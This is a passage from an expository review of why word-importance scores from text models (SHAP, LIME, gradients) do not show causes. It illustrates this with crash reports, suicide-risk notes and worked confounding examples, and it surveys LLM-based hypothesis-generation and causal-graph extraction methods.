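*A Cross-Cultural Crash Pattern Analysis in the United States and Jordan* (2025) applied this procedure to 6,359 police reports from Missouri and the same number from five Jordanian highways. A BERT-based model classified the crashes as fatal or non-fatal with 99.5% accuracy for Missouri and 99% for Jordan. Only 7.5% of the Missouri crashes and 1.9% of the Jordanian ones were fatal, so a program that always answered "non-fatal" would already be right 92.5% and 98.1% of the time.

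For fatal crashes in Missouri, the words with high SHAP scores included "overturned", "alcohol", "hours", "scene" and "hospital". The researchers interpret some of these as signs of delayed emergency response. But officers also describe fatal crashes differently from minor ones. One fatal report states that a deputy coroner pronounced the driver dead at the scene, and gives the time. "Scene" and "hours" may therefore score highly because someone died, not because help came late. The researchers removed some words that reveal the outcome, such as "fatality" and "pronounced", but deliberately kept "death" and "killing", so some of the model's accuracy probably comes from reports that state the outcome.

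In the Jordanian reports, "technical" scored highly. The paper takes the word to mean mechanical faults and recommends stricter vehicle inspections. But one report mentions a specialised technician who estimated the damage, and "expert" and "specialized" were also prominent in the reports of fatal crashes. "Technical" may therefore often refer to the person who assessed the cars.

The paper acknowledges that SHAP "does not establish causation", then recommends better guardrails, faster emergency response and more enforcement against drunk driving. The word scores are not evidence for these recommendations, though much of this may be good advice. Other crash studies describe their results in similar terms. *Explainable Language Models for the Identification of Factors Influencing Crash Severity Levels* (2024) used the same kind of model and SHAP on Missouri reports, and *Injury Severity on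 Traffic Crashes* extended LIME from single reports to a whole collection.

In *CrashSage*, Zhen and Yang (2025) turned database records of crashes in Washington State into short narratives. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict whether a crash had caused serious injury or death, which it did with 74% accuracy. They then used gradients to score the words in the narratives. In one crash with minor injuries or none, the year "2022" scored 4.28 and the place name "Chelan" 3.39. "Hit-and-run" scored 3.68, although the crash wasn't a hit-and-run according to the narrative. "Improper passing", which one of the drivers had been doing, scored only 1.00.

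In the narrative of a serious crash, "intoxication" scored 2.68 although it was negated by "no". Zhen and Yang suggest, plausibly, that the model gives weight to whether intoxication was present or absent. But a list of top words for the whole collection would show "intoxication" without the "no". *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions* (2025) scores whole sentences, which at least lets readers see the negation but doesn't make the scores causal.

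### Suicide risk in veterans' notes

*Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) compares clinical notes on 4,584 US veterans who had died by suicide with notes on 22,657 who were still alive, matched by hospital, date and the risk an existing program had predicted. Three language models each turned the words of a note into lists of 768 numbers, which the researchers averaged over the note. A series of decision trees then predicted suicide from the averages.

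This design ruled out the usual gradient scores. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, which gradients can't capture, and the trees received only averages over each note's words. Levy and colleagues instead used SHAP to find which of the 768 averages mattered most to the trees. They then scored each word by how far its numbers in those positions were from the note's average, and averaged these scores over a random sample of notes. The result measures how unusual a word was in the positions the trees relied on, but not how the prediction would change without the word.

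The top words depended heavily on the language model. "Suicide" ranked fifth among the 40 words listed for Clinical Longformer and 33rd for BioClinicalBERT. It was missing from the list for Clinical BigBird, whose top three words were "call", "name" and "note". Yet BigBird gave the best predictions of the three models in six of nine comparisons. Some of the difference may come from the patients, because the researchers explained each model only for the risk groups and time periods where it had done best.

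None of the models predicted well from text alone. Depending on the model and group, a randomly chosen patient who had died scored higher than a randomly chosen survivor 51% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the highest-risk patients over the longest period, the results were indistinguishable from guessing. Even a faithful explanation of such a model largely describes noise.

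The researchers dropped all notes from the last six days before a death so that the model couldn't learn from reports of the suicide itself, a sensible precaution that the crash study lacked. But words on the Longformer list such as "minute", "bed" and "restraint" probably come from notes about patients whom staff were watching closely. If so, they predict suicide because staff had already recognised the danger, and they aren't evidence that close observation is harmful. Levy and colleagues similarly suggest that words like "skin" and "bowel" may be indirect signs of chronic illness or of injuries from an earlier attempt.

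### A helicopter that seems to kill patients

A word's score can be far from the real-world effect of what the word describes. Suppose a hospital has notes on 1,000 injured patients, of whom 200 have severe injuries. Ambulance crews call a helicopter mainly for severe cases, so the notes mention a helicopter for 160 of the 200 severe cases and 40 of the other 800 patients.

| Injuries | Helicopter | Patients | Death rate | Deaths |
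|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | yes | 160 | 30% | 48 |
| Severe | no | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| Less severe | yes | 40 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Less severe | no | 760 | 5% | 38 |

A model that sees only whether a note contains "helicopter" will learn to predict a (48 + 1) / 200 = 24.5% chance of death for notes with the word and a (16 + 38) / 800 = 6.75% chance for notes without it. Deleting the word lowers the prediction by 17.75 percentage points in every note that contains it, so its average score is +17.75, which would put it near the top of any list of factors.

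In both groups, though, patients with a helicopter die less often. If every patient had one, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 8% would die. If nobody did, 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12% would. If severity is the only confounder, the helicopter therefore lowers deaths by 4 percentage points on average. The score correctly describes the model but not the helicopter's effect on deaths. Notes on a million patients in the same proportions would produce the same +17.75, because a larger collection reduces chance variation but not confounding.

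### Other words that predict without causing

If the model also used each patient's severity, "helicopter" would lower its prediction by 10 points for severe cases and 2.5 points for the rest, which are the correct effects. This works because severity is the only confounder here and the notes record it perfectly. In real notes, severity may be missing, or spread over dozens of words that the model has only partly learned to use.

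A list of high-scoring words doesn't identify the confounders either. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfoundingSHAP* that SHAP scores for a model of an outcome pick out whatever predicts the outcome, whereas a confounder must also influence who gets the treatment. Their method instead uses Shapley values to divide up the bias, which is the gap between the simple comparison and the true effect. In the helicopter example this gap is 17.75 − (−4) = 21.75 points, and the method would attribute all of it to severity. But the method assumes that researchers have measured every confounder, so it can't detect a missing one.

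Words that are effects of the outcome are a separate problem. Readers can easily tell that "coroner" is not a cause of death, but such words can also distort the scores of other words, which is harder to notice. *cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses a case in which the outcome and an unrelated factor both influence a third variable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 crashes are fatal and 100 involve a fuel spill, including 10 of the fatal ones, so spills are unrelated to deaths. The police close the road whenever there is a death or a spill, and never otherwise.

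If a report mentions a closed road but no spill, there must have been a death, so the model predicts one with certainty. If it mentions both, the model predicts a 10% chance of death. Deleting "spill" from such a report raises the prediction from 10% to 100%, so the word scores −90 percentage points, which could be misread as evidence that fuel spills prevent deaths.

Correlated words, such as "stage IV" and "metastases", can also share credit or take it from each other. A word can even score higher than the real causes. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) gives an example with three independent causes of an outcome and a fourth variable that depends on the same causes but has no effect on the outcome. The causes could be three injuries, the outcome the length of a hospital stay, and the fourth variable a nurse's first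 impression of how serious the injuries are.

Ma and Tourani measured the model's accuracy as the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains, and used Shapley values to divide that share among the four variables. Each of the three causes got 0.165, and the fourth variable, the nurse's impression, got 0.255. The impression scores highest because it summarises all three causes, yet the model explains 75% of the variation with or without it. Someone who used these scores to choose what to treat would start with the impression, even though it is not one of the causes.

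### Reading the scores backwards

A model can predict a cause from its effects as easily as it can predict effects from their cause, and some researchers do the former on purpose. In *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025) collected 23,801 comments that American football fans posted on the forums of twelve NFL teams during games. They trained a small network to predict from each comment how likely the fans' team was to win at that moment. A separate model calculated the target probabilities from the state of the game.

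Kaeberlein and Alikanhi then scored the words with leave-one-out, SHAP and LIME, and ranked them by their median scores. Among words used at least 100 times, "terrible" and "worst" were associated with losing, while "catch", "drive" and "kick" were associated with winning. Online comments don't decide football games, so they interpret the scores in the opposite direction, as showing how winning and losing affect what fans write. They argue that this is valid because a model learns correlations, which have no direction, and researchers always have to supply the causal direction.

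They are right about correlations, and clearly right about the direction in this case, but the scores don't measure how much winning or losing changes the use of a word. Suppose teams are winning half the time and losing the other half. Fans write "pathetic" in 1% of comments when losing and 0.1% when winning, and "defense" in 30% when losing and 20% when winning. A comment with "pathetic" then comes from the losing side 91% of the time, and one with "defense" 60% of the time, so a model would give "pathetic" a much higher score. But losing adds 10 percentage points to the use of "defense" and only 0.9 to the use of "pathetic", although "pathetic" changes more in relative terms. Counting the words would give both the absolute and relative changes without a model.

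Confounding is still possible after the reversal. Fans of a weak team often mention its coach, and the team is usually losing, so the coach's name could score as a sign of losing even if fans mentioned him just as often when the team was winning. Comparing comments only within each team's forum would help. The fuel spill problem can also occur. Fans might write "garbage" because their team is losing or because the referees made a bad decision. If a comment also contains "refs", "garbage" is weaker evidence of losing, so the model could score "refs" as a sign of winning.

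The network also seems to predict poorly. Its mean squared error was 0.074. If the win probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 would give an error equal to their variance, 1/12 or about 0.083, and using the comments would reduce that error by only about 11%. The true improvement would be larger if many of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, as they are late in one-sided games, and smaller if most were close to 0.5.

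A short comment can't reveal much about the game's score, but a median over a hundred uses of a word can still pick up a real pattern. Fans almost certainly write "terrible" more often when their team is losing. The less obvious findings need other evidence. For example, LIME linked "announcers" and "commentators" with winning. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi explain this by saying that fans of a team that is playing well become defensive about criticism, and they quote a comment that fits. But the word scores would be the same if fans of winning teams had more time to complain about the broadcast.

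### True to the model or true to the data

A Shapley value depends on what the model would predict if some features were unknown. For a table of numbers, software usually fills the gaps with values from other examples and averages the predictions. Researchers disagree about which examples to use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on what the explanation is for.

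One option is to ignore the known features when filling in the unknown ones. If all we know is that a patient's injuries are severe, the software fills in "helicopter" 20% of the time, its rate in the whole collection. Chen and colleagues call the resulting scores *true to the model*, because a feature that the model doesn't use always scores zero. However, the model has to make predictions for unlikely combinations of features.

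The other option is to use only examples that match what is known. For a severely injured patient, the software then fills in "helicopter" 80% of the time. These scores, called *true to the data*, spread credit over correlated features, including features that are not inputs to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using survey data on 25,535 people. The first method gave body mass index a score of zero, but the second gave it credit because it correlates with the other features.

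The first method, which gives scores that are true to the model, works better for someone who wants to change a model's decision. Chen and colleagues tested this on loan applications by replacing each applicant's highest-scoring features with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they chose the features by these scores than when they used the other method's scores.

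For scientific discovery, they favour the second kind of score, which is true to the data. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. They identified more of the 40 genes with the second kind of score than with the first. But the first kind worked about as well when they used a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and it took seconds instead of six hours.

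The gene test was an unusually favourable case for finding causes through correlations, because all 40 causes were among the features and none of the features was an effect of the drug response. "True to the data" means true to the correlations in the data, which point in the wrong direction in the helicopter example.

### Causal Shapley values

A third way to fill the gaps is to follow a causal graph. *Causal Shapley Values* defines the prediction for a set S of known features as

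v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where f is the model's prediction, x_S are the known values and do() is an intervention, as with the sprinkler. In the helicopter example, setting the injuries to severe makes a helicopter more likely, but setting the helicopter to "yes" leaves the injuries as they were.

Suppose a model uses injury severity and helicopter transport to predict a patient's chance of death. For a severely injured patient who arrived by helicopter, it predicts 30%, compared with an average of 10.3%. The explanation must account for the difference of 19.7 percentage points.

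| How unknown features are filled in | Severe injuries | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| True to the model | +24.85 | −5.15 |
| True to the data | +13.6 | +6.1 |
| Causal, severity → helicopter | +21.85 | −2.15 |
| Causal, helicopter → severity | +16.6 | +3.1 |

The helicopter's score in the third row is the average of two changes in the prediction, one from adding the helicopter before severity and one from adding it after. Adding it before severity lowers the average prediction from 10.3% to 8%, and adding it after lowers the prediction from 32% to 30%. The score is therefore the average of −2.3 and −2, or −2.15 percentage points. The first step of the "true to the data" method is instead based on the assumption that a helicopter patient probably has severe injuries, which raises the prediction from 10.3% to 24.5% and makes the helicopter look harmful.

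The last two rows use the same model and data, but reversing one arrow in the graph changed the helicopter's score from negative to positive. The data don't show which way the arrow should point. *Causal Shapley Values* likewise gives four graphs for two correlated features, all of which fit the data equally well. Obesity and sleep apnoea, for instance, might each make the other worse, or they might share a genetic cause. Someone has to supply the graph, using experiments or knowledge of the subject.

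*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the graph from the data instead, using an algorithm that checks which features become independent of each other once others are held fixed. Such checks can rule out many graphs, but they can't determine the direction of the arrow between two correlated features on their own. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) addresses the amount of computation required. With n features there can be 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, each requiring its own causal calculation. The paper shows how to obtain all the results from a single causal model, though the graph still has to be correct.

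Text makes this harder because the graph has to represent events, while the model's input is words. An injury can lead to a helicopter flight, but whether either appears in the note also depends on who wrote it and what they thought was worth mentioning.

Even with the correct graph, a causal Shapley value explains the model's prediction, not the patient's death. If the word "helicopter" is the model's only feature, it gets 24.5 − 10.3 = +14.2 points whatever the graph looks like. In the crash example, we know that spills lead to road closures and have no effect on deaths, but the causal Shapley value of "spill" is still −40.5 points for a report that mentions both a spill and a closed road.

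## Finding hypotheses in text datasets

A list of high-scoring words doesn't show how each word is used in the texts. If "oil companies" is typical of Democratic speeches in Congress, the speakers could be praising the companies or attacking them. Some newer methods produce whole statements, such as "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", and test them on texts they haven't used before. These statements are easier to interpret, but whether they support conclusions about causes depends mainly on how the data were produced.

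### How HypotheSAEs works

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced a method called HypotheSAEs. It takes texts with known outcomes, such as speeches labelled with the speaker's party, and produces a chosen number of hypotheses:

1. Convert each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the embeddings as roughly a thousand features.
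2. Use Lasso to predict the outcome from the features, adjusting it until exactly the desired number of features, say 20, have weights other than zero.
3. For each remaining feature, show GPT-4o ten texts in which it is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, and ask what distinguishes them. Do this three times and keep the name that best separates strong from weak examples.
4. Have a cheaper language model mark which held-out texts fit each name, and test whether the marks predict the outcome.

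The last step matters because a feature can predict the outcome well while its name fits the feature badly. Movva and colleagues measure prediction by *separation*, the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the feature. They prove that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, the separation of the name differs from that of the feature by at most

(1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the feature and without the named concept)

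Precision is how often the feature is active when the named concept is present, and recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.30, and both the feature and the concept are absent from 95% of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the name's separation can be lower than the feature's by at most 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.11, so it must be at least 0.19. If they are both 0.7, it can be lower by up to 0.32, so the name might not predict the outcome at all.

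To check whether HypotheSAEs finds real patterns, the researchers built datasets with known answers. In one, the outcome was 1 for Wikipedia articles on any of five topics and 0 for the rest. HypotheSAEs identified two of the topics exactly and came close on the others, for instance by naming roads in New York State when the topic was roads in the whole Northeast. It scored 0.58 for agreement with the true topics, where 1 is perfect. BERTopic, which groups texts with similar embeddings, scored 0.48. NLParam and HypoGeniC, which rely more heavily on a language model to propose and score hypotheses, scored 0.15 each. On a similar dataset of congressional bills, HypotheSAEs scored only slightly higher than BERTopic, 0.67 compared with 0.65.

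Real data has no known answers, so the researchers put all 20 hypotheses into one regression and counted how many still predicted the outcome in held-out texts.

| Dataset | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, which of two got more clicks | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Congressional speeches, party | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Restaurant reviews, stars | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |

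In a longer run on the speeches, 33 of 100 hypotheses passed. An earlier study had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, and counts of those phrases ranked a random Republican speech above a random Democratic one 61% of the time. Adding the 33 hypotheses raised this to 74%. The standard HypotheSAEs run on the speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with about 15 hours and $70 for NLParam.

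### Why use a sparse autoencoder at all?

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly at some other tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations of them. In one, which used 113 yes/no tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's own internal numbers. In the other, prompting a model to mention a given concept worked better than turning up the matching feature.

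Peng and colleagues, who also created HypotheSAEs, argue that autoencoders are poorly suited to these tasks. The researcher already knows the concept, and it is easier to work with the model's original numbers because an autoencoder loses some information when it rewrites them. But nobody can train a classifier for a concept they haven't thought of, whereas an autoencoder provides a list of concepts to search that nobody had to choose beforehand. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher couldn't have named the answer in advance. For example, people are familiar with surprise but may not know that it predicts clicks on headlines.

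This explains why the same tool can fail at detection but succeed at discovery. A language model can also propose concepts the researcher hadn't considered, so this doesn't show that discovery requires an autoencoder.

### Ten thousand tests at once

HypotheSAEs trains its autoencoder on the researcher's own texts, and the smallest training set in its tests had about 8,000 texts. Many experiments have only a few hundred participants. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson 2025, last revised November 2026) therefore proposes using an autoencoder already trained on the internal activations of an open language model. The model processes each text, and each autoencoder feature is recorded as 1 if it is active anywhere in the text and 0 if not, which gives about 10,000 indicators per text. In an experiment, the researcher compares how often each feature appears in the treatment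 and control groups.

With so many comparisons, some will appear significant by chance. Carlson gives the example of a treatment that affects 100 of 10,000 concepts. If the researcher tests each concept at the usual 5% level and detects all 100 real effects, 5% of the remaining 9,900, or 495, will also pass by chance, so 83% of the 595 findings will be false.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. HypotheSAEs uses it for its 20 hypotheses, so each needs a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong by chance) below 0.0025. With 10,000 tests, the threshold would be 0.000005. The correction keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, but small real effects rarely pass.

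Carlson instead accepts a few false findings and limits the chance of having many. The researcher chooses a number, such as five, and the procedure keeps the probability of five or more false findings to at most 5%. To do this, it simulates how large the differences would be by chance. The simulations preserve the correlations between concepts, which helps because many concepts overlap and their tests are far from independent. It then sets the threshold so that the fifth-largest difference exceeds it in only 5% of simulations.

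This guarantee holds when the sample is large and the permitted number of false findings is small. Researchers can check it on their own data by randomly assigning participants to fake groups and running the whole procedure, since any finding is then false.

A second language model names each concept that passes, using the ten texts in which the concept is most active. A third reads held-out texts and judges whether each fits the name. Carlson calls a finding well interpreted if these judgements match the indicator more than 75% of the time. This is a weak requirement for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 10% of responses, a name that fits no responses at all still matches the indicator 90% of the time. Precision and recall would reveal this problem. Carlson gives formulas for both but reports only accuracy.

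### Inflation, policing and office emails

Carlson applied the framework to experiments from three earlier studies.

| What people wrote | Texts | Concepts tested | Findings, allowing no false ones | Findings, allowing up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of inflation after reading an expert's | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Explanations of inflation after reading the news | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
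| Why someone opposed defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Office emails, with or without ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the last two columns, the procedure keeps the chance of exceeding the permitted number of false findings to 5%. Allowing up to four false findings made a large difference. In the news experiment, the stricter rule gave three findings, including the word "a" or "an" before "result", and none had a well-scoring name. The looser rule gave 17, including more talk of supply and demand and of labour shortages.

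In the experiment in the first row, by Peter Andre and colleagues, a third of the participants read an expert explanation that blamed US inflation on pent-up demand after the pandemic. Another third read about an energy crisis, and the rest were a control group. The next day, everyone explained inflation in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 16 factors and found that reading about pent-up demand raised mentions of it by 37.8 percentage points and lowered mentions of the energy crisis by 7.9.

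Carlson's method found the increase without anyone choosing the categories. A concept named for words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" rose by almost the same amount. Mentions of the war in Ukraine and of other countries fell, but the method found no drop in any concept specifically about energy. This suggests that the explanation drew people's attention away from international causes in general. The method also found more talk of greed and of Joe Biden taking office, which the hand-coding had missed. Many of the 162 findings are variations on demand and spending, so they are not all separate effects.

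### When the text is the response, and when it is the cause

Participants were randomly assigned an explanation of inflation to read, so the differences in what they wrote are effects of what they read, apart from the few findings that may be false. The language model only helped to measure these effects. They are effects on people's answers, which may differ from effects on their beliefs. Many of the concepts closely matched the wording of the expert's text, and Carlson thinks it plausible that some participants wrote what they thought the researchers wanted.

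The email experiment, by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, includes claims of both kinds. A random half of the professionals could use ChatGPT for a writing task. Carlson analysed the emails of managers and human resources staff, whose task was to write to a whole company about a sensitive topic. Access to ChatGPT made them more likely to write "I hope this email finds you well" and to use reassuring language, and less likely to end sentences with exclamation marks. With only 138 emails, the large-sample guarantee is less certain, but the direction of causation is clear.

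In the full experiment, access to ChatGPT also raised human graders' marks for the writing by 18%. Carlson suggests that warmer and more formal language may be part of the reason, but random assignment of ChatGPT doesn't establish that the language mediated the effect. ChatGPT probably changed many things about the emails, and the graders might have responded to any of them. To find out whether reassurance raises marks, researchers would have to vary the reassurance itself.

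When text is the supposed cause of an outcome, a feature that predicts the outcome is only a candidate cause. This applies to most of the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs. For example, giving a certain speech does not make someone a Republican, and a reviewer who mentions plans to return to a restaurant probably does so because they liked the food.

### From headline patterns to tests

Headlines are a better case because there are experiments on them. Between January 2013 and April 2015, the website Upworthy ran 32,487 tests in which it randomly showed visitors one of several headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks. Banerjee and Urminsky compare headlines within each test, where the article is the same, so that they don't confuse the effect of the wording with that of the topic.

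If one headline gets more clicks than another in a well-run test of this kind, the headline caused the difference, apart from chance, but the test doesn't show which of the headline's features were responsible. In the held-out data of Movva and colleagues, headlines that mentioned being surprised, shocked or unprepared beat their rival 16 percentage points more often than headlines that didn't. Headlines that asked the reader a question won 12 points less often. An editor who turns a statement into a question may also shorten it or hold back a detail, and randomly assigning visitors to headlines doesn't separate the effects of these changes. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) narrows the comparison to 417 tests in which one headline poses a question and the other doesn't, but the two headlines can still differ in other features.

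In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross (2024) used language models, machine learning and psychology experiments to generate hypotheses from more than 32,000 headline tests. They then checked some of these hypotheses on another 1,600 tests and more than 5,000 social media posts. Describing physical reactions was associated with significantly more engagement, and focusing on the positive side of human behaviour with significantly less.

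They also tested mentions of multimedia, such as videos or GIFs, which increased engagement in one setting and decreased it in the other. Both results were statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect may differ between the two audiences, or the mentions may go with different kinds of content in the two settings. Either way, a publisher who applied the finding from one setting to the other would have reduced engagement.

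Testing a hypothesis on a new dataset protects well against flukes and, as the multimedia case shows, against overgeneralising. It protects less well against confounding, since features that occur together in the old headlines probably occur together in the new ones too. A direct test requires writing versions of a headline that differ only in the feature and assigning them at random.

### EXPERIGEN

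Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, went as far as such an experiment, although on web forms instead of headlines. Their system, EXPERIGEN, uses two language model agents, a Generator and an Experimenter, in a loop:

1. The Generator proposes a hypothesis that seems plausible and differs from those already accepted, such as "Counterarguments that use citations are more persuasive".
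2. The Experimenter works out which features it needs, has a language model label each text for them, and runs a statistical test in code.
3. The Generator revises the hypothesis in light of the result, for instance by asking for a possible confounder to be held fixed.
4. After a set number of rounds, the system keeps the hypothesis if it has passed a Bonferroni correction for those rounds. With ten rounds, it needs a p-value below 0.005.

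The correction covers only the revisions of one starting idea. With 100 worthless starting ideas, around five could still pass the test. When comparing methods, the researchers therefore counted only hypotheses that also passed a corrected test on held-out data. EXPERIGEN found two to four times as many of these as earlier methods.

Its hypotheses also led to more accurate predictions. GPT-4o used them to predict the party of congressional speakers with 79.4% accuracy, compared with 73.9% using hypotheses from HypotheSAEs and 72.6% using those from HypoGeniC. On headlines, accuracy was 70%, 61.9% and 63.2%, respectively. But GPT-4o scored 68.2% on headlines without any hypotheses, so most of the 70% came from the model's prior knowledge.

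HypotheSAEs did worse than HypoGeniC, which uses no autoencoder, on all five standard text tasks, each of which has fewer than 1,000 examples. It did better only on the speeches, where it had 40,000 examples. Training a sparse autoencoder from scratch therefore seems to help mainly with large collections, while agents can work with small ones.

The researchers report a false discovery rate below 5%, compared with 20 to 25% for earlier methods. This rate is the share of accepted hypotheses that data scientists rejected after manual review. It therefore differs from Carlson's statistical guarantee and excludes any errors the reviewers overlooked.

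Some accepted hypotheses are clearly only possible causes. On a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, the first people to reply succeeded 19.9% of the time and later ones 9.5%. Replying early may help, or the forum's most skilled debaters may reply sooner.

For the web forms, EXPERIGEN found that horizontally centred forms with a soft shadow had 3.8 times the sign-up rate of others. A large consumer brand then showed half of a page's visitors a form with this design and the other half its usual form. The new design brought in about 15,100 sign-ups, 4.4 times as many as the 3,400 from the usual form. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the new design caused the increase. The test can't separate the effect of the centring from that of the shadow, because the brand changed both.

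### Patterns that reverse

HypotheSAEs reported that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was a sign of a Republican speaker. Sengupta and colleagues found that it is mainly a phrase of the majority party, whichever party that is. In the sessions with a Democratic majority, the pattern reversed, and EXPERIGEN rejected the hypothesis. The original finding had passed its test on held-out speeches because those came from the same collection, in which about 95% of the speeches were from sessions with a Republican majority.

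For example, suppose the majority party uses the phrase in 30% of its speeches and the minority party in 10%, and each party gives half the speeches in every session.

| Sessions | Speeches | Republican speeches with the phrase | Democratic speeches with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican majority | 9,500 | 30% | 10% |
| Democratic majority | 500 | 10% | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 29% | 11% |

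The bottom row shows a gap of 18 percentage points that has nothing to do with being a Republican. As in the helicopter example, more data in the same proportions wouldn't help.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) changes the selection step of HypotheSAEs to account for such groups. Researchers name the covariates, which are other recorded facts about each text, such as its date or topic. One version compares texts only with others in the same group and gives each group equal weight, so that a common group doesn't outweigh a rare one. In the table, the two 20-point gaps would cancel out, and the phrase would no longer look partisan. The other version estimates a separate effect for each group, so it can detect that the effect changes direction between groups.

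The researchers tested both versions on summaries of congressional bills, which they arranged so that they knew the right answers. In one test, the differences to be found were in topics that were rare in one of the two sets of bills. In the other, the differences reversed after 2011. A language model scored each hypothesis 1 if it matched the right answer, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise.

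| Method | Rare topics | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Original selection, ignoring groups | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Comparison within groups, equally weighted | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Separate effect for each group | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Names based on examples of the right answers | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Each version helped with the problem it was designed for but did no better than the original on the other problem. With one covariate, estimating separate effects roughly doubles the number of quantities to estimate, and rare groups provide little data for them. A researcher therefore has to judge whether a reversal is likely before choosing a version, or look at the groups separately.

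Xu and colleagues also tried the within-group version on transcripts of maths lessons, where the outcome was how well teachers dealt with students' mistakes. The original method produced hypotheses about keeping order, such as using management language to enforce compliance. The within-group version, with behaviour management as a covariate, produced some about teaching, such as having students explain concepts to each other. Across the lessons and a set of congressional speeches, experts rated the hypotheses unique to the within-group version 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.5 for those unique to the original. This is weak evidence because there were only five such hypotheses per method and two experts per dataset.

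Xu and colleagues point out that the covariates don't turn the hypotheses into causal claims. For example, the method could not have shown that "unanimous consent" was the majority's phrase if nobody had recorded which party held the majority.

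## Three kinds of causal graph drawn from texts

A hypothesis from HypotheSAEs or EXPERIGEN links one feature of a text to one outcome. A causal graph must also show which causes act through which others. Language models have made such graphs easy to draw from texts, but researchers use the term "causal graph" for at least three different things.

Suppose a company has 1,000 reports on forklift accidents in its warehouses. Many investigators blamed careless drivers. The reports also record how long the driver had been at work, whether the driver braked late, how badly people were hurt and whether anyone called an ambulance. A language model reads each report with the description of the injuries removed and predicts whether someone was seriously hurt.

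| Graph | What an arrow means | Possible arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Stated causes | someone wrote that one thing caused the other | carelessness → accident |
| Causes in the world | changing one thing would change the other | long shift → late braking → serious injury → ambulance |
| The model's route to its prediction | changing how the model reads one concept would change another concept or the prediction | report → "ambulance called" → prediction of serious injury |

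All three graphs can be correct at once. Investigators may have blamed carelessness in most reports, even if the drivers braked late because of long shifts. Mentioning an ambulance can raise the model's prediction of injury, even though calling one doesn't cause injuries. A manager who wants to reduce injuries needs the graph of causes in the world.

### Extracting stated causes

Engineers can use the causes stated in texts to study failures. *Failure Event Mining With Fine-Tuned Large Language Model* (Zhang, Sohag and colleagues, 2026) describes one model trained to find passages about causes in failure reports from US nuclear power plants, and another trained to extract the cause-and-effect pairs. Serious failures are rare in this industry, so the pairs from near misses usefully add to what engineers know about how failures start and spread.

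Hagen, Allein and Potthast (2026), in *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality*, did this on a larger scale with 807,335 post titles from Reddit's science forum. Their program has four steps:

1. Decide whether a title contains a causal statement at all.
2. Mark the phrases that could be causes or effects, and decide for each pair whether the title asserts a causal link, denies one or does neither.
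3. Complete phrases that are unclear out of context.
4. Arrange the phrases from general to specific, so that someone who looks up spinal cord injuries can also find claims about injuries in general.

The third step has to preserve details. One title reports that eating peanuts in infancy may prevent peanut allergy, and without "in infancy" the claim makes no sense. Hagen and colleagues used fixed grammatical rules for this step because a language model changed the meaning too often. For example, the model turned a title about dogs learning to sniff urine for cancer into one about dogs that sniff out explosives.

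The finished graph has 198,641 links, each with the title it came from. Of these, 8,564 (4.3%) are denials, and for 143 pairs the graph contains both an assertion and a denial. A record of what people have claimed should include both, although a causal graph in the usual sense can't. Most earlier graphs left denials out. Two of them, CauseNet and Cause Effect Graph, contain the claim that vaccines cause autism, which extensive research does not support.

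Hagen and colleagues measured the steps with F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The scores were 85 to 87% for detecting causal statements, 70 to 73% for marking the right phrases, and 89 to 97% for deciding how two phrases are related. In the last test the program received correctly marked phrases, so the whole sequence is presumably less accurate. In one typical error, the program read the title "Ultraslow earthquake indicates deep crustal movement" and recorded the earthquake as a cause of the movement, although the writer had presented it only as evidence.

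### Causal statements in longer documents

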